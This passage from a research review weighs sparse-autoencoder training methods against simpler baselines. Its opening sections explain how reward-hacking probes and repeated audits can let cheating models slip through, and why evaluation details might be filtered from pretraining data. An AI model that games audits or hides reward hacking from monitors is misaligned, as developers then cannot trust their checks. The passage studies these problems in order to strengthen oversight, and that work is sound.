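| Uses it in the loss or the reward, or to filter training data | Directly, throughout training |
| Keeps whichever version of the model scores best | By selecting among finished models |
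| Retrains after each failed audit until a model passes | By selection, with more risk at each attempt |
| Traces the failure to a cause, confirms the cause by other means and fixes it | Only a little, if the fix doesn't target the score |
| Cancels the release and doesn't retrain | Not at all |

Developers can easily overlook that using a tool to filter training data makes it part of training. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes as monitors that detect when a model cheats to earn a reward. If a developer discards every rollout that such a probe flags, the probe affects what the model learns, even though its score never enters the reward. Cheating that the probe misses stays in the training data and still earns a reward.

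Retraining after failed audits can let audit results influence training even if the training software never receives a score. Suppose each retraining has a 20% chance of removing a fault, a fixed model always passes, and the audit misses the fault in 10% of models that still have it. A single attempt has an 8% chance of producing a faulty model that passes. The chance rises to 18% with up to three attempts, and to 29% if the developer continues until a model passes, because each retraining creates another opportunity for the audit to miss the fault. The true risk could be higher, because developers who know what the audit detected may choose changes that affect the audit result more than the model's behaviour.

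If finding the cause of a failure raises the chance of a real fix to 60%, the chance of ending up with a faulty model falls from 29% to 6%. This is a good reason to let some people see the details of an audit, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they traced the Russian answers to bad data. A developer could give those details to a separate team that investigates causes, tell the training team only what to repair, and keep another tool, unused on earlier versions, for the final audit.

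Outside assessors can hold that last test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations by staff working on site, with an agreement on what Transluce can publish. OpenAI's arrangements also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The conflict-of-interest rules matter particularly for Goodfire, which develops training methods as well as tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the four assessors OpenAI chose but argues that they don't get the same access as employees, which OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

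When developers publish a safety report, readers need to know at least which internal signals affected training, which tools were kept out of it, and how many audits failed before one passed. A pass on the tenth attempt deserves more suspicion than a pass on the first, because nine failures suggest that the retraining rarely fixes the fault.

Publishing the exact design of a test is risky because future models may train on the description. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering details of evaluations and oversight out of pretraining data. The arguments so far are mostly conceptual, and Cam wants more experiments before making formal recommendations. With filtering, a developer could publish a test in full without its own models learning about it, but other companies' models could still learn about it unless those companies filtered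 their data too.

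## Judging whether the autoencoder produced the gain

A method built on an SAE usually differs from its baseline in several ways. It may also add a term to the loss, use more labelled data or train for longer. The SAE accounts only for the part of the gain that disappears when something simpler replaces it, such as a probe, the raw activations, a set of single neurons, or a method that works on text alone. If a method raises a score from 50 to 56, and the same method with raw activations reaches 55, the SAE accounts for one point of the six.

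### The results that lowered expectations

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on recognising harmful requests in kinds of prompt that the detector had never seen, a task where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They trained the detector on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, and some were combined with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training). The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. Some contained alarming text with a harmless instruction, such as to repeat it in capitals.

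They reasoned that a classifier built on a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a probe on the whole activation. But on Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe generalized better. On the new kinds of prompt, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted it well but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

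They also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered the ranking score by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. The larger drop on new prompts matters for training because the model keeps producing text unlike the examples a developer used to choose the feature.

The SAE did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, and Smith and colleagues realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before training the probes, so the SAE contributed to the winning probe. The team still moved most of its effort away from SAE research, but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

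*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but broader result. By Peng and colleagues' count, the study covered 113 classification tasks, and it included settings with scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAEs beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. Simple methods, such as collecting the texts on which a linear probe is most active, also found accidental patterns in data about as well as SAEs did.

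### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from machine-written labels for SAE features, so each concept had an SAE feature that at least nominally matched it. The supervised methods used 144 examples per concept.

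For steering, a judge model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

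| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

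Choosing the feature with labelled examples fixed most of the SAE's weakness at detection, which suggests that poor feature labels caused much of it, but it did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. The right control therefore depends on how the feature is used. A probe is a good control when a feature supplies a score or a penalty, but a weak one when a feature steers rollouts. For the looping responses in *Qwen-Scope*, the obvious control would be a prompt telling the model to repeat itself.

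Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single words rather than abstract ideas, and that better labels might improve the SAE's results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, a feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They kept the best 50 matches among features that also affected the model's output, and chose a steering strength for each. The SAE then steered nearly as well as LoRA, but still less well than prompting.

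The two results are compatible. Jørgensen and Hansen chose which concepts to test based on the features in the dictionary, so they measured how well an SAE steers when it has a good feature. A developer who wants to change one particular behaviour can't choose the concept to suit the dictionary.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues draw a distinction that explains most of these failures. In detection and steering, someone names the concept first. SAEs do better at finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand, as when researchers use one to list possible reasons people click on a headline.

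That defence applies to only some of the work on training. Developers who penalise Chinese features, produce endless loops or write refusal data already know which behaviour they are targeting before they look at the autoencoder's features. They could collect examples of that behaviour and fit a probe, as Goodfire did for hallucinations.

The defence applies better to methods that don't start from a named concept. Gap-filling searches for subjects that a dataset lacks, SAEPO compares solutions without a preset definition of good reasoning, and the steering adapter revealed that preference data rewarded formatting. Even with these methods, the SAE may be needed only to discover the concept. Once developers know that a reward model favours bold text, they can easily make pairs of responses with and without it, and train a probe on them to replace the SAE.

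### Single neurons

SAEs became popular partly because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, human raters gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In November 2026, Goodfire published evidence that neurons in current models are much easier to understand.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neurons.

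Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The exact shares depend on how many weak activations one counts. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated responses grew out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

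Using neurons requires no dictionary training, introduces no reconstruction error, and avoids the risk that a feature disappears when the dictionary is trained from a different random seed. A developer could easily rerun SASFT with neurons by ranking them with the same monolinguality score, penalising the few most specific to Chinese, and keeping everything else the same. If code-switching fell as much as it does with SAE features, SASFT would not need an SAE.

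It might not fall as far. The descriptions work best for strong activations, and telling a neuron's texts from random ones is much easier than telling accidental repetition from requested repetition. A language may also involve many neurons across many layers, and an SAE on the residual stream can pick up their combined effect as one direction. The November findings also provide no evidence that a neuron is harder to bypass than a feature. But because of those findings, future papers ought to include neurons as a control.

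### What each method had to beat

The table compares each training method with the strongest baseline that doesn't use an SAE, among the comparisons described so far. Gains are in percentage points or benchmark points unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Task | Largest model | Strongest control without an SAE | Gain over that control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedSelect | Choosing instruction data | 13B | Longest instructions or variety of tags | −3 to +5 |
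| H-MSAE | Choosing 50,000 conversations | 8B | Quality scores with equal length quotas | +0.7, on a 4B model |
| MONA | Matching data to a task | 8B | Shallow text features or keyword search | About +0.5 to +1 |
| Less is Enough | Writing missing examples | Llama, Mistral and Qwen | Best of seven other synthesis methods | +3.8 on toxicity |
| Qwen-Scope safety data | Refusals | 8B | Random synthetic examples | +5.75, all from fewer false refusals |
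| SASFT | Language switching | 9B | Token penalty or language reward | Fewer switches in 28 of 30 settings |
| CAFT | Unwanted generalisation | 32B | Principal components | Worse, with 2.4% misaligned answers against 0.5% |
| SAE-Tuning | Maths reasoning | 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | −0.1, at far lower cost |
| CoCoMix | Pretraining | 1.4B | Knowledge distillation | Positive |
| SARM | Scoring responses | 4.3B | Skywork's model, trained on related data | +1.8 |
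| SparseRM | Scoring with few labels | 9B | The whole activation | −0.3 to 0 in scoring, +0.3 to +1.2 in the trained policy |
| SAFER | Cleaning preference data | 3B | Random removal | About +1 to +2 |
| FPO | Preference training | 9B | TDPO-2 | None clear, with less memory |
| SAEPO | Maths and code | 7B | Ordinary autoencoder | +1.6, on a 1.7B model |
| Steered loops | Endless repetition | 30B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Much less repetition |
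| Control Reinforcement Learning | Choosing features to steer | 2B in the main tests | Forcing a valid answer | +0.4 on general knowledge |

CAFT, SparseRM and SAEPO come closest to the ideal test, which replaces the SAE and changes nothing else. The SAE did worse than its substitute in CAFT, about equally well in SparseRM and somewhat better in SAEPO. The larger gains come from comparisons where the control also differs in other ways. SASFT has the best results against competing methods, but those methods penalise words or reward whole responses rather than acting on activations. A comparison with a penalty on a probe trained to recognise Chinese would have separated the benefit of using an SAE from the benefit of acting on activations.

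### How much SAEPO's scores can bear

SAEPO's controls are unusually thorough, which makes it a good case for seeing how much a benchmark average proves. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raised GRPO's maths average from 35.56 to 38.68, a gain of 3.1 points. The published percentages and benchmark sizes translate into these numbers of solved problems:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved with GRPO | Solved with SAEPO | Contribution to the average gain |
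|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 988 | 1,006 | 0.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 145 | 149 | 0.1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 316 | 328 | 0.4 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 65 | 81 | 1.0 |
| AMC | 83 | 22 | 29 | 1.4 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Seven AMC problems account for 1.4 points of the 3.1-point gain in average accuracy. Each benchmark counts for a sixth of the average, so one AMC problem has as much weight as 16 GSM8K problems. If every problem counted equally, accuracy would rise by 2.0 points, from 53.4% to 55.4%.

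If the two models succeeded and failed independently, the standard error would be about 7 points for the AMC gap of 8.4 points, and about 1.7 points for the average gap of 3.1 points. The true errors are probably smaller, because both models tend to solve the same easy problems. How much smaller depends on how many problems only one of the models solved, which the totals don't show. If SAEPO solved seven AMC problems that the other model missed, and missed none that the other solved, a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 64 tries. If it gained 17 problems and lost 10, the same net gain of seven could easily occur by chance. A confidence interval based on the results for each problem would distinguish the two cases.

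Repeated training runs deal with a different kind of luck. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with three random seeds:

| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.56 | 36.29 | 36.25 | 36.03 |
| THR, the best rival for token credit | 36.72 | 36.58 | 37.02 | 36.77 |
| SAEPO | 38.68 | 39.82 | 39.47 | 39.32 |

The gap between SAEPO and GRPO barely changes from seed to seed, and its 95% interval runs from about 2.8 to 3.8 points, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain it. But every run used the same 2,878 problems, so the interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how SAEPO would do on other problems. Results from the other models offer some reassurance. In 36 comparisons across three models, two algorithms and six maths benchmarks, SAEPO scored higher than its baseline 29 times, tied 5 times and scored lower twice.

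It is less certain how much of this gain comes from the SAE, because each control that replaces it was run only once. The control using raw hidden states scored 36.53, which is 1.0 point above GRPO with the same seed but only 0.5 above GRPO's three-run mean. SAEPO scored 2.15 points higher than this control. Judging by the spread in the table, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.7 points by chance, so the lead is probably real. SAEPO's 1.6-point lead over an ordinary autoencoder is weaker evidence, because it is about twice the expected variation, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

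SAEPO's score depends about as much on its settings as on the SAE. With an average of 4 active features per token instead of 8, it scored 36.54, no better than raw states. Its score also ranged from 36.73 to 39.32 as the researchers varied the temperature, which sets how strongly the closest matches dominate the comparison. The raw-state control appears to have used the temperature chosen for SAE features. Raw activations may need a different one, so tuning the temperature for them could narrow the gap.

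Zhao and colleagues may also have chosen the settings because they did well on these benchmarks, since the default layer, sparsity and feature weight each came first in their tests. However, the two further seeds scored higher than the original run, which probably wouldn't have happened if the original had scored well by luck.

With Qwen3-4B, SAEPO solved 52 of 228 LeetCode problems and GRPO solved 25. That gap is too large to explain by the choice of problems, but it comes from one training run of each method, and only more runs could show whether either run was unusual.

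### What the SAE costs

The SAE that Zhao and colleagues used for Qwen3-1.7B took 8.1 GPU-hours to train, and one SAEPO run took another 6.4. A developer without an SAE could spend the same 14.5 GPU-hours on about 640 steps of plain GRPO, compared with 250 in the experiment, so that would be the right control for a single run. If the SAE is reused for ten runs on the same base model, training it adds less than an hour to each.

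Storing an SAE for every layer takes a lot of space. In *Qwen-Scope*, the encoder and decoder for one layer of Qwen3-8B each have 4,096 × 65,536 weights, or 537 million together. At two bytes per weight, that is 1.1 gigabytes for one layer and 39 for all 36, more than twice the size of the language model. A probe for one layer has 4,097 numbers and takes up about 8 kilobytes.

A method that uses a few pre-activations can avoid most of this computation, because each one needs only a single row of the encoder. A penalty on four features then takes about as much compute as four probes. This doesn't work for top-k activations, because whether a feature stays on depends on the pre-activations of all the others.

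The cost of labelling depends on how much of the dictionary a developer wants to read. At an assumed tenth of a cent per label, one layer of Qwen3-8B would cost about $66 and the whole model about $2,400. The examples that Wu and colleagues generated to train a direction for one concept cost less than a cent. A full set of labels is therefore worth paying for if a developer wants to search thousands of concepts, but not to change just one. Shared labels lower the cost, but they are now available for neurons too. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its users.

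Even with labels, someone still has to read the results. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, note that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or word choice. They have tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn before applying the SAE, which leaves far fewer feature activations to read.

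A new base model needs a new SAE, and a heavily fine-tuned one may need a refreshed SAE. Smith and colleagues found that training an existing SAE further on chat data worked about as well as training a new one from scratch, so a refresh can take fairly little compute, but the features still have to be chosen and tested again.

### A checklist for reading these papers

1. Find the experiment that replaces only the SAE. If there isn't one, credit the gain to the whole method.
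2. Check that the replacement suits the job. A probe is a fair rival for scoring text, while prompting or a difference between average activations is a better one for steering.
3. See whether the researchers tuned the control's layer, strength and other settings as carefully as the SAE's.
4. Look for help from labels or a stronger model. If GPT-4o chose the features, it might have done the task without them.
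5. Turn percentages into numbers of problems, and recompute the average with every problem counting equally.
6. Count the training runs, including those for the control. More runs guard against luck in training, and more test problems guard against luck in the test.
7. Prefer results on text unlike the examples used to choose the features.
8. Add the cost of the SAE to the budget, and ask what the baseline could have done with the same amount.
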